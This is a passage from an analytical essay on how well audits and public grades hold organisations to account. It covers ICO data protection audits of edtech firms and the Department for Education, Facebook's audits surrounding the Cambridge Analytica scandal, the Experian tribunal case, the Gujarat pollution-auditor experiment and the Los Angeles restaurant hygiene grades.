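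| What the auditors found | Share of providers |
|---|---|
| Records of data use were incomplete or lacked required information | Almost 90% |
| Privacy information was not detailed enough | Around 80% |
| The provider could not show how it had built children's privacy into its products | Nearly 80% |
| The provider failed to document data breaches properly or followed the wrong reporting procedure | Over 70% |
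| The provider made its own decisions about some uses of pupils' data, and so had the legal duties of a "controller" | Almost 70% |
| The provider had not carried out a data protection impact assessment | Over 40% |

Most of the companies saw themselves as "processors", which handle data on a school's instructions and have fewer duties. Many had nonetheless reused pupils' data to develop products, and some had trained AI features on it. One had sold anonymised pupil profiles for education research. Security was generally good.

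The auditors issued 596 recommendations, 139 advisory notes and 118 notes of good practice. The companies accepted 98% of the recommendations. Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*, another law firm's account, adds that the ICO is working with 12 of the 28 companies for up to a year to make sure they carry out the improvements. Leiu explains that these are the companies where the ICO considered the risks highest.

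The 28 companies are a small part of the industry, since the Department for Education estimates that England has up to 1,200 education-technology businesses, according to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*. Mills & Reeve's *Edtech* (2026) calls the 28 a representative sample. That fairly describes the range of products but not the companies, because all of them had agreed to take part and the ICO had looked for widely used products.

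The sample's coverage looks much better if one counts schools instead of companies. Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* reports providers' estimates that the audited pupil databases were in over 85% of UK schools, and the safeguarding and data-integration products in over 90%. Even if the unaudited companies were all faultless, which is unlikely, the audits would still have found problems in software that most British pupils use.

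### Results without names

Neither programme produced a public grade for any company. The ICO sent each company its own report and published one anonymised report for each sector. The recruitment report gives the results as anonymous case studies and counts of recommendations. None of the accounts of the education-technology audits mentions assurance ratings.

Several people have requested more information under freedom of information law. In December 2024 the ICO released the 42 advisory notes from the recruitment audits but redacted anything that would identify a company, citing an exemption that protects the work of regulators. In June 2025 it refused to release the names and audit results of the education-technology companies it had audited in 2024 (ICO, *IC-393131-T1Y4*, 2025). It also withheld some of the information sought in a later request about the recruitment audits (ICO, *IC-520660-G9P6*,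 2026).

Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had been breaking the law. She is right, and schools cannot favour the better suppliers without knowing which they are. The suppliers' trade body replied that the ICO had found substantial good practice and that the sector was willing to be open with the regulator.

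The case for anonymity is that companies can refuse a voluntary audit, and more of them would presumably do so if they expected the regulator to publish their failings by name. The ICO audited 28 companies and produced failure rates that the whole sector can learn from. But because the companies are anonymous, parents and schools have to trust the regulator to deal with the worst offenders, and nobody else can check whether a particular company kept its promises.

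### How far the numbers can be trusted

Self-selection affects every figure from a voluntary programme. Refusals by companies with something to hide make the audited group look better than the rest, while the ICO's preference for risky organisations may make it look worse. Nobody can work out which effect is larger without knowing whom the ICO approached and who refused.

Because companies volunteer for these audits, good results are weaker evidence about the sector than bad ones. When auditors find that most volunteers misunderstood their legal duties, those failures are real regardless of what the other companies are like. If volunteers are better than average, the sector as a whole is doing worse than the audits suggest. Good ratings, however, may reflect little more than which companies chose to take part.

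The measures of success are weaker still, because the ICO's auditors both write the recommendations and judge whether organisations have acted on them. This matters even if the auditors are honest. An auditor who wants a high acceptance rate can get one by recommending things that organisations don't mind doing, so a rate of 98% or 99% year after year could mean that auditors are persuasive or that they are undemanding. Accepting a recommendation is also easy at the time, particularly when the alternative is arguing with a regulator that can fine you. The totals also give a missing signature on a policy the same weight as an urgent security hole.

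Many audits have no matching follow-up in the annual figures. The ICO completed 25 follow-ups in 2022/23, against 71 audits that year and about 48 the year before. Some follow-ups were probably still to come, and some audits may not have needed one. But the 96% success rate covers only the organisations that the auditors went back to, and it can't be assumed to hold for the others.

Even when a company completes a recommendation, it may not have prevented any harm. It may write an excellent risk assessment for a product that was never going to hurt anyone, or write one and then ignore it. Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* reports that the ICO received no evidence that the failings in education technology had harmed children. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means that the programme has no count of harms against which to measure a later fall. The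 ICO's *Recruitment rewired* covers separate work on employers' use of hiring tools, based on evidence from over 30 employers that talked to the regulator voluntarily. The ICO's *Key findings* from that work state that the work "did not cover outcomes".

To show that audits reduce harm, the ICO would need a comparison group. It could take a list of similar companies, audit half at random and count the data breaches and upheld complaints at all of them over the next few years. Researchers have run randomised trials of auditors in other fields, but the ICO's published figures include no such comparison. Without one, it is impossible to separate the effect of an audit from the effects of a new law, a scandal at a competitor or a company's own plans to improve.

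The 5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology* points out that academic researchers had highlighted failings in school software similar to those the ICO found, several years before its audits. The audits added commitments from the companies to change and access to their internal records.

### The changes the ICO documented

The ICO's best answer to these doubts is a list of changes organisations made after an audit. In its review of 2022/23, the ICO describes games companies that added a checkpoint to their development process, where they decide whether a whole project can go ahead based solely on the children's code. Companies also turned off riskier features by default for under-18s in the UK, including chat, friends lists and push notifications. The Department for Education introduced a data-sharing service with clearer responsibilities.

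These examples are more convincing than the acceptance rates. A default setting affects every child who opens the game, and a checkpoint that can stop a project is much closer than another policy document to what people want from an AI developer's safety committee. The ICO says its staff saw evidence of the changes at the games companies, but it chose the examples and didn't name the companies, which already had to follow the children's code. The Department for Education was making its changes under a formal programme of voluntary compliance with the regulator, so it was under more pressure than an auditor's advice alone would create.

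Over 73% of the audited organisations that answered a later survey in 2022/23 said the audit had directly improved their data protection culture. But one organisation called a few of the recommendations "quite trivial", and another said its technology did not allow some of the changes to its systems. People who have just spent weeks on an audit may want to believe it was worthwhile, but they also know things about their organisation that an outsider doesn't.

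The clearest case of an audit making a difference comes from the education-technology programme. Some providers were using subcontractors whose terms allowed them to keep children's data for AI training. According to Government Technology, a number of the providers learned this only during the audits. They could have read the terms earlier, but did so only when auditors asked questions.

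## Data protection audits of large organisations, case by case

Four well-documented cases show what happened at individual organisations in the years after an audit, which the ICO's programme figures rarely do. Two concern Facebook, and both overlap with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The other two began with compulsory ICO audits, one of a government department and the other of the companies that keep Britain's credit records.

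### The Irish regulator and Facebook, 2011 and 2012

Facebook's Dublin subsidiary was legally responsible for the data of every user outside the United States and Canada, so Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner regulated it. In August 2011 Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Commissioner that an app installed by one Facebook user could collect data about that user's friends without asking them. His group, Europe versus Facebook, lodged 22 complaints in all, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook Ireland complying with Data Protection Commissioner on recommendations* (2013). The Norwegian Consumer Council and several individuals also complained.

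The regulator's own staff carried out the audit between October and December 2011. According to the abstract of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011), they used their office's standard method and had the company's full cooperation. They also tested how parts of the website worked. A table from the later re-audit, reproduced by The Sociable, lists some of these checks. The auditors confirmed, for example, that Facebook deleted data from unfinished registrations after 30 days, and that it deleted a user's facial profile when the user switched off photo-tag suggestions. They also found that one app could pass its authorisation token, a kind of digital key, to another app the user had never approved.

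Overall, the auditors found that Facebook had a positive approach to privacy. The company agreed either to implement their "best practice" improvements or to consider them positively. The auditors verified that an app could not get more data than the relevant settings allowed, but they did not think Facebook could keep data secure by relying on developers to follow its rules. They also noted that the easiest way for users to keep their information from friends' apps was to turn off all apps, including the ones they used themselves.

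The auditors had planned a formal review for July 2012, and the regulator published its re-audit that September. By then Facebook had turned off facial recognition for new users in Europe and agreed to delete existing facial templates by 15 October. Facebook had four weeks to deal with some unfinished items, such as advertising targeted using sensitive data. The regulator marked most of the others "satisfactory response", including the recommendation that Facebook do more to stop apps from accessing data without permission. On friends' data, it said only that Facebook should re-examine giving users an option short of turning off apps altogether.

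The re-audit was favourable to Facebook, and an employee of the company emailed it to officials at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, on the day it came out. The campaign group EPIC (2018) later obtained the email under freedom of information law.

Facebook did not restrict apps' access to friends' data until April 2014. Early that year the academic Aleksandr Kogan, working with Cambridge Analytica, used an app to collect the data of people who took a paid personality test, and of their Facebook friends. Facebook told an Oireachtas committee (2018) that 15 people in Ireland had installed the app, but that up to 44,687 may have been affected because a friend had installed it.

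The auditors had therefore seen the weakness more than two years before Kogan used it. Schrems said the regulator had ordered only cosmetic changes. A spokesman for the regulator replied that it had recommended changes after both audits and that Facebook had been slow to make them (The Irish Times, *Facebook privacy flaw was flagged with Irish regulator in 2011*). The regulator also told journalists that Facebook had kept insisting it had a lawful basis for sharing friends' data, partly because its policy banned developers from selling the data (Irish Legal News, *Facebook resisted Irish data protection clampdown in 2011*). This defence was weak because the auditors had already said that trusting developers to obey a policy was not enough.

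Both accounts are probably partly right. The regulator did raise the problem, but the entry in its 2012 table is much milder than its later description of the dispute. A "satisfactory response" also referred to Facebook's reaction to a recommendation, not to the remaining risk. The check on app permissions could not have exposed the danger, because Facebook's default settings allowed Kogan's app to collect friends' data even when the permissions worked as intended.

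### The assessments under the FTC's 2012 order

While the Irish regulator was auditing Facebook, the company was settling a privacy case with the FTC. The resulting order, which took effect in August 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have it assessed by outsiders every two years after an initial report. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* explains that the order also forbade Facebook to misrepresent the extent of third parties' access to users' data, or what it did to verify those parties' privacy protections.

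Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the work. In the assessment for 2013 to 2015, PwC (2018) lists its methods as inquiry, observation, and inspection or examination. These are ordinary audit methods, but their value depends on whom the assessors question and which records they see.

In its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), which covered 2015 to 2017, PwC examined "Management's Assertion" that Facebook had established and implemented a comprehensive privacy programme. PwC judged this claim by Facebook's managers against "Company-specific criteria". Its first assessment, which covered the 180 days to February 2013, took the same form.

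PwC concluded that, for the two years to February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information, as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK*. Here "reasonable assurance" refers to the protection that the controls gave users, a third meaning alongside the accountants' and the ICO's.

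EPIC says Cambridge Analytica collected the data between 2014 and 2016, so the collection overlapped with two of PwC's reporting periods. Facebook learned in 2015 that Kogan had shared the data. It banned his app and demanded that everyone who had improperly acquired the data delete it. Cambridge Analytica certified that it had done so, but in March 2018 Facebook learned from the media that this might not be true.

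AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) could not establish whether PwC knew about the leak, because the published report was heavily redacted and PwC declined to comment. If Facebook never mentioned the leak, its assessors missed a major test of the controls they were certifying, which points to a problem with access. If Facebook did mention it, PwC decided that it was compatible with a favourable opinion, which points to a problem with judgement or criteria. These problems need different remedies, but the redactions prevent the public from finding out which one occurred.

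The American lawyers Chris Hoofnagle and Megan Gray have criticised FTC assessments in general. Hoofnagle objects that the client defines the standard in an assessment, whereas someone else normally defines it in an audit. Gray objects that assessors rely too heavily on what the company tells them. The wording of PwC's opinions supports much of Hoofnagle's objection and shows why Gray's is plausible, although PwC did not rely only on what managers told it.

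The usual defence of these assessments is that they were never meant to be full audits. The order asked for a check on a privacy programme, and a sound programme can still suffer a breach. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected PwC to guarantee that no data would leak, but a less convincing excuse for its favourable opinion. The order specifically concerned third parties' access to data, and during the period under review Facebook discovered that a developer had passed on the data of millions of people. Readers of the opinion could reasonably expect the assessors to have considered how Facebook's privacy controls dealt with this.

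PwC's next assessment, for 2017 to 2019, was more critical. It faulted Facebook for mismanaging employees' privacy training and for failing to vet new products and features properly, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. This is some evidence that auditors will criticise the companies that hire them. But PwC did some of this work after the scandal had broken and the FTC had reopened its investigation, when a clean report would have been much harder to defend.

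The FTC announced in July 2019 that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy and had failed to run a reasonable privacy programme. It imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order, which took effect in April 2020.

### What the new order changed

Under the new order, the assessor must gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) adds that the report had to "identify any gaps or weaknesses", so the assessor has to look for problems even if the programme as a whole seems adequate.

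Other changes put pressure on Facebook's leaders. The company had to create an independent privacy committee of its board and a programme covering ten areas, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally every quarter, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Having to vouch for a programme gives a board member or chief executive a personal reason to ask what the assessor found.

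The consulting firm Protiviti (2021) delivered the first assessment under these rules in June 2021, addressed to Facebook's chief privacy officer and copied to the board's privacy committee. Protiviti praised the company's investment and the programme's scope but also found gaps and weaknesses. Facebook said in its own summary that the key foundations were in place and that some were "still developing". This result is more informative than PwC's 2017 opinion because the company and the FTC can use it to decide what to examine next.

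The public learned much less. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a version in which redactions hide the name of the process that Protiviti evaluated and even the number of documents it reviewed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weak points could help an attacker, but disclosing the number of documents would carry no such risk and would help readers judge how thorough the assessors were. The new order may well have produced better audits, but outsiders can't verify most of the improvement.

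### The ICO and the Department for Education, 2020

In Britain, two campaign groups, Defend Digital Me and Liberty, complained to the ICO in 2019 about the National Pupil Database, in which the Department for Education keeps school pupils' records. ICO staff met the department that November and discussed a consensual audit, according to Forbes Solicitors' *ICO Conducts Compulsory Audit of the DfE* (2020). The ICO then decided to make the audit compulsory because the database held so much information about children, and issued an assessment notice in December.

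Tes reported that the ICO's auditors worked at the department's offices in London, Coventry and Sheffield from 24 February to 4 March 2020. That is eight working days, compared with the three to five the ICO now plans for an AI audit. The department also agreed to add a second database, the Learning Records Service, to the audit after a breach there.

The ICO's audit of the Department for Education made 139 recommendations, more than 60% of them urgent or high priority, and found some direct breaches of data protection law. Nobody had formal, proactive oversight of how the department governed its information, and the ICO said that data protection "was not being prioritised" (Trendall, 2020, *DfE broke data-protection law, ICO investigation finds*).

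Officials had rejected only about 12 of 400 applications to use the department's data. This 3% rejection rate proves little by itself, since most of the applicants may have had good reasons. But the auditors also examined how officials made these decisions. The approach was designed to find a "legal gateway" that would fit the application rather than test it against firm criteria, according to FE Week's *DfE broke student data protection laws, damning ICO audit reveals*. An auditor who did not read the decisions could wrongly conclude that a department was well controlled because it had an impressive application form and a busy approvals team.

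The department accepted all 139 recommendations. The ICO said it would keep monitoring progress and take enforcement action if the department fell behind schedule, according to IAPP's *ICO releases Department of Education audit results*. The department sent its formal response to the libraries of Parliament in January 2021, so MPs could see what it had promised. It was publicly accountable for its results, unlike the companies in the ICO's recruitment and education programmes, which were anonymous.

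The breach at the Learning Records Service led to a separate investigation. A company called Trustopia had gained access to the database, and gambling companies had benefited. In November 2022 the ICO (2022) reprimanded the department for lacking adequate measures against unauthorised access. A reprimand is a public rebuke and carries no fine.

The ICO said that the breach had not prompted the audit. The two coincided, so the audit came too late to prevent the misuse, and it would be unfair to blame the auditors for it. The breach is better seen as evidence of the harm that can follow when a department gives access to children's records without checking closely enough who is asking.

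By the time of the reprimand, the department had removed access to the Learning Records Service from 2,600 organisations and strengthened its registration process. It was also checking for excessive searches and removing organisations that no longer used the service, according to the ICO's *Department for Education warned after gambling companies benefit from learning records database* (2022). These are solid signs of progress, because an organisation without a login can't misuse the database. But the department was responding to an audit, a breach, an investigation and bad publicity all at once, so nobody can say how much the audit contributed. Some of the department's work also continued into 2025.

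### The credit reference agencies, 2018 to 2024

The Department for Education accepted what the ICO told it. Experian did not, and the dispute lasted years.

Experian, Equifax and TransUnion are Britain's three largest credit reference agencies. Lenders use them to check whether people pay their debts, but the agencies also sold data for marketing. In 2018 the ICO began investigating this side of the business, using compulsory audits of the three agencies and three other data brokers, according to SCL's *ICO finds “widespread and systemic data protection failings” at credit reference agencies* (2020). The investigation did not cover core credit checks.

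The auditors found that the agencies were trading people's data, and adding to it, without those people's knowledge. Businesses, charities and political parties used the resulting products to find new customers, pick out people who could probably afford a service, or build profiles. The ICO called this processing "invisible" and thought it had probably affected millions of adults. The ICO's *Investigation into data protection compliance in the direct marketing data broking sector* (2020) stresses that people cannot assert their rights over data if they don't know who has it.

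Equifax and TransUnion made enough changes to satisfy the regulator, which took no further action against them. The regulator served Experian with an enforcement notice in October 2020, and Experian appealed.

Experian argued that the ICO was presenting its own preferences as legal requirements and had misunderstood the business. It also said that compliance would force it to close its offline marketing services, according to a law firm's client alert on JD Supra. The central question was how much a company must do to tell people that it has their data. The law requires transparency, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a notice on a website is enough or the company must write to everyone.

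The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, ruled in February 2023, more than a year after its hearing. It mostly sided with Experian and replaced the ICO's notice with its own. Conventus Law's *Transparency is central but perhaps only if you care to read* highlights the tribunal's willingness to weigh business interests and raises the question of what the ruling means for the ICO's ability to take meaningful action.

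The ICO appealed in turn, mainly on transparency, according to the judicial summary of *Information Commissioner v Experian Ltd* (2024). The Upper Tribunal dismissed the appeal in April 2024. The ICO (2024) regretted that the flaws the judges had identified in the first ruling were not enough to overturn it, but said it valued the clarity on several key points. A month later it decided not to take the case further.

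The ICO used its power to compel an audit and obtained evidence from inside all three companies, so access was not the problem. It ran into trouble when it tried to turn its findings into an order, because it then had to persuade judges that the law required what its staff wanted. An appeal normally suspends the notice, so a company with good lawyers can continue a contested practice while the case is heard.

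The ICO may have been wrong about what the law required, and independent tribunals exist partly to catch such errors, so the result was not simply a defeat for privacy. If it was wrong, the two agencies that did not contest its demands may have made changes that a tribunal would never have ordered. Fear of enforcement can make companies comply quickly even when the regulator has misread the law.

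In an audit scheme, a criterion such as "be transparent" leaves room for years of argument, while "write to each person within a month of obtaining their data" would leave much less. A precise criterion can still be a bad one, and may go out of date as technology changes. But a regulator that plans to enforce an auditor's conclusion needs to know before the audit which criteria would survive an appeal.

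### What the cases share, and what they cannot establish

In three of the four cases, the auditors found the main problem. The Irish auditors questioned how Facebook relied on app developers, and the ICO's auditors identified the department's permissive approach to sharing data and the agencies' hidden trade in it. The delays came afterwards, while organisations argued, appealed or worked through long lists of fixes.

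| Starting point | Later event | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Schrems complains about friends' data, August 2011 | Facebook restricts apps' access, April 2014 | 2 years 8 months |
| The FTC's first order takes effect, August 2012 | The FTC announces that Facebook's privacy programme was inadequate, July 2019 | Almost 7 years |
| The ICO finishes its visits to the Department for Education, March 2020 | The department is still closing audit actions, June 2025 | Over 5 years |
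| The ICO begins to investigate data brokers, July 2018 | The ICO gives up its case against Experian, May 2024 | Almost 6 years |

An audited company can redesign its products many times in such a period. A follow-up at six months is useful partly because it can show that a company and its auditor disagree while a regulator still has time to act. The Irish re-audit, which came nine months after the first report and well over a year before Kogan collected his data, would have been the natural time to insist.

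Only PwC's assessments gave no public warning of the problem. They were also the only ones done by a firm that the company had hired, using criteria specific to that company. One firm's work for one client is far too little evidence to conclude that private auditors are worse than regulators. PwC differed from the regulators in who hired it, its instructions, its legal powers and its criteria, and any of these could explain the result.

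These four cases also do not show how often audits fail. They are famous because they involved a scandal, millions of children's records or a long court battle. An audit that led a company to close a loophole in time would probably not result in newspaper stories or a tribunal judgment. Two of the cases concern the same company and scandal, so they are not independent.

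## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors and public grades

A single case, such as PwC's work for Facebook, cannot show how much an auditor's findings depend on who hires it. Economists have tested this by changing how auditors get their work and comparing the results. Their best experiment took place in western India, mostly among textile factories. Evidence on public grades is weaker, and the best-known finding has not held up well.

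### Polluters who chose their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment had to hire and pay a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from staying with one plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

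Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Hardly anyone trusted the results, and the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use, so its review was mostly a formality. The industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, on the grounds that the regulator was not following them up.

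Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and chose about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
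- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the other plants, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same pollutant at the same place, under both sets of rules. The figures below are approximate.

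| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

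Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

"Just under the limit" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. A made-up figure in that range makes a plant look compliant but not conspicuously good. Auditors even reported such figures for some plants that were much cleaner, probably because inventing a number cost less than measuring a very low one. Under the new rules, auditors still reported far more readings in that range than the re-checks found, so the practice had not disappeared.

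Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that chose and paid it. Because the comparison is within firms, the new scheme attracting more honest firms can't explain this difference. The firms were capable of accurate work and did more of it when the plant could no longer choose or pay them.

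### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

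The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which often remained over the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For plants at less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. A moderately dirty plant was therefore unlikely to face these threats even if its auditor reported honestly.

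The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year, even though the regulator could shut them down for it. The researchers measured emissions at these plants too. When they looked only at plants that had filed reports, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance, which suggests that some of the worst polluters had avoided audits under the old rules. If plants avoid audits in a compulsory scheme, avoidance is likely to be a bigger problem in a voluntary one.

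### Why the parts are hard to separate

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the most effect, because every plant in the treated group got all four. Testing all 16 combinations would have left about 30 plants in each group, too few for a reliable answer. It would be useful to know, since re-checking a fifth of the readings is much easier to arrange than taking away a company's choice of auditor.

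The parts also seem to depend on each other. Auditors who are paid more but face no re-checks can keep the extra money and still invent figures. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some re-checking. Random assignment will not produce good measurements if the fee is too low to pay for them.

The researchers have weaker evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports at the other plants stayed flat. This looks like an effect of the bonus, but the researchers had not assigned the bonus at random, so something else that changed for the treated plants at the start of that year could also explain it. The evidence on re-checks comes from the plants that still hired their own auditors. After one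 of these plants was re-checked, its auditor reported more accurately at plants of this kind, presumably because the auditor now thought it could happen again.

The bonus and the re-checks are the easiest parts to copy. This evidence gives some reason to try them even where companies keep control of hiring, but it is much too thin to show that they would be enough. The ICO can now demand expert reports and reject the expert a company nominates, which is a weaker version of assignment.

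Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries and that two years is a short time. The engineers doing the re-checks might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. They also suggest that random assignment needs adapting where an auditor takes a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing, and that it might be better there to assign an auditor for several years than for one.

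### More inspections, chosen at random

While this experiment was running, the same researchers tested a simpler idea, inspecting plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The regulator's own staff, not private auditors, made these visits.

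Plants in the group with extra visits only slightly improved their compliance. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, so an official who counted visits and citations would have called the programme a success. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters.

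The likely reason is that the regulator already knew roughly which plants to inspect. When it chose for itself, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate, from a simulation based on the experiment, that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. They also found that the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution, so it could have targeted its inspections even better.

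Random selection helped in the experiment where it replaced plants' own choice of auditor, because plants have a reason to pick lenient ones. It did little in the experiment where it replaced the regulator's choice of which plants to visit, because the regulator was already trying to find the worst plants and random selection sent its staff to many clean ones. This supports the ICO's practice of choosing organisations by risk, although an occasional random audit would still show how well it judges risk.

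### Auditors in supplier factories

The Gujarat auditors measured chemicals, but auditors who check working conditions rely more on interviews, records and judgement, as an auditor of an AI developer would. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Big brands use these audits to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct.

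According to the researchers' summary of the study, audit teams reported fewer violations at a supplier they had visited before. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer, as did all-male teams. Teams reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, which fits the results from Gujarat.

These findings don't prove that the auditors missed anything. Nobody assigned the teams at random or recounted the violations. A team may find less on its second visit because the supplier fixed the problems from the first, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run. The link with training is harder to explain away, because there is no obvious reason for less-trained teams to get the cleanest factories. However, a brand might well send its best auditors to suppliers it already distrusts.

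The study is useful mainly because it adds to the possible reasons auditors report few violations. Discussion of auditor independence tends to focus on money, but familiarity with the company and lack of skill can have the same effect. An unpaid team of beginners, for example, would be independent of the company but might still find very little.

### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C on cards to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), reported that inspection scores rose and that customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

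The last result became famous because it linked an inexpensive grade card to people's health. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the finding about illness in 61% of the local debates the paper identified.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained hospital data going back to 1983 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the grading began. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Illness was already falling across the region by 1998, and Los Angeles happened to introduce its grades during that decline.

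In neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues reran the original analysis as if other Southern California counties had introduced grades that year, and found the same apparent benefit there.

They also identified a mistake in the statistical model. The model was based on a sound idea, which was to compare the change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles with the change elsewhere, then subtract the same comparison for other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. The table shows this calculation, using the rest of Southern California as the comparison region. The figures are changes in the logarithm of hospital admissions after 1998, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

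| | Foodborne illness | Other digestive disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Rest of Southern California | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Difference | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves almost nothing. But the original model used the average of the comparison area's two trends, −0.05, for both types of illness instead of a separate trend for each. Foodborne illness in Los Angeles then seems to have fallen by 0.15 more than elsewhere, and other disorders to have risen by 0.14 more. The model adds these two errors and so estimates a large benefit of about 0.28.

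With all of California as the comparison, the corrected model still showed an apparent benefit, although a smaller one. Once Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, another very common cause of food poisoning, the benefit became statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result therefore depends a good deal on which counties and germs one includes.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and his coauthors responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the reply still omitted the outbreak's 1994 peak, and that adding just two earlier years of data made the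 effect disappear.

Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument. Grades in Los Angeles could have affected other counties, since restaurant chains operate in several, but it would be odd if they had cut salmonella twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles itself. This doesn't show that grades are useless, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers and offer no reason to doubt those findings. Restaurants may well have cared about their grades without anyone's health measurably improving.

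### What happens to a grade that people care about

The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the cards first appeared to 83% by 2003, according to Transparency Policy, a website about public disclosure schemes. Kitchens may have become cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more generous (grade inflation). In either case, diners learn less from an A when almost every restaurant has one. The same two explanations could apply to the ICO's ratings, about three quarters of which were in the top two grades in 2022/23.

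In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), Ho examined restaurant inspection records from several places and treated San Diego as a case of grade inflation. In New York, inspectors differed so much that a restaurant's grade was unreliable, as Ho and colleagues recall in their later paper. The grading system also distorted how the city used its inspectors' time.

Random error in inspections can push grades up. In Los Angeles, a restaurant can ask for one extra inspection a year. Owners who get a bad grade through bad luck will ask for another visit, but those who get a good grade through luck won't. The posted grades will gradually become too high, even if inspectors are strict on average.

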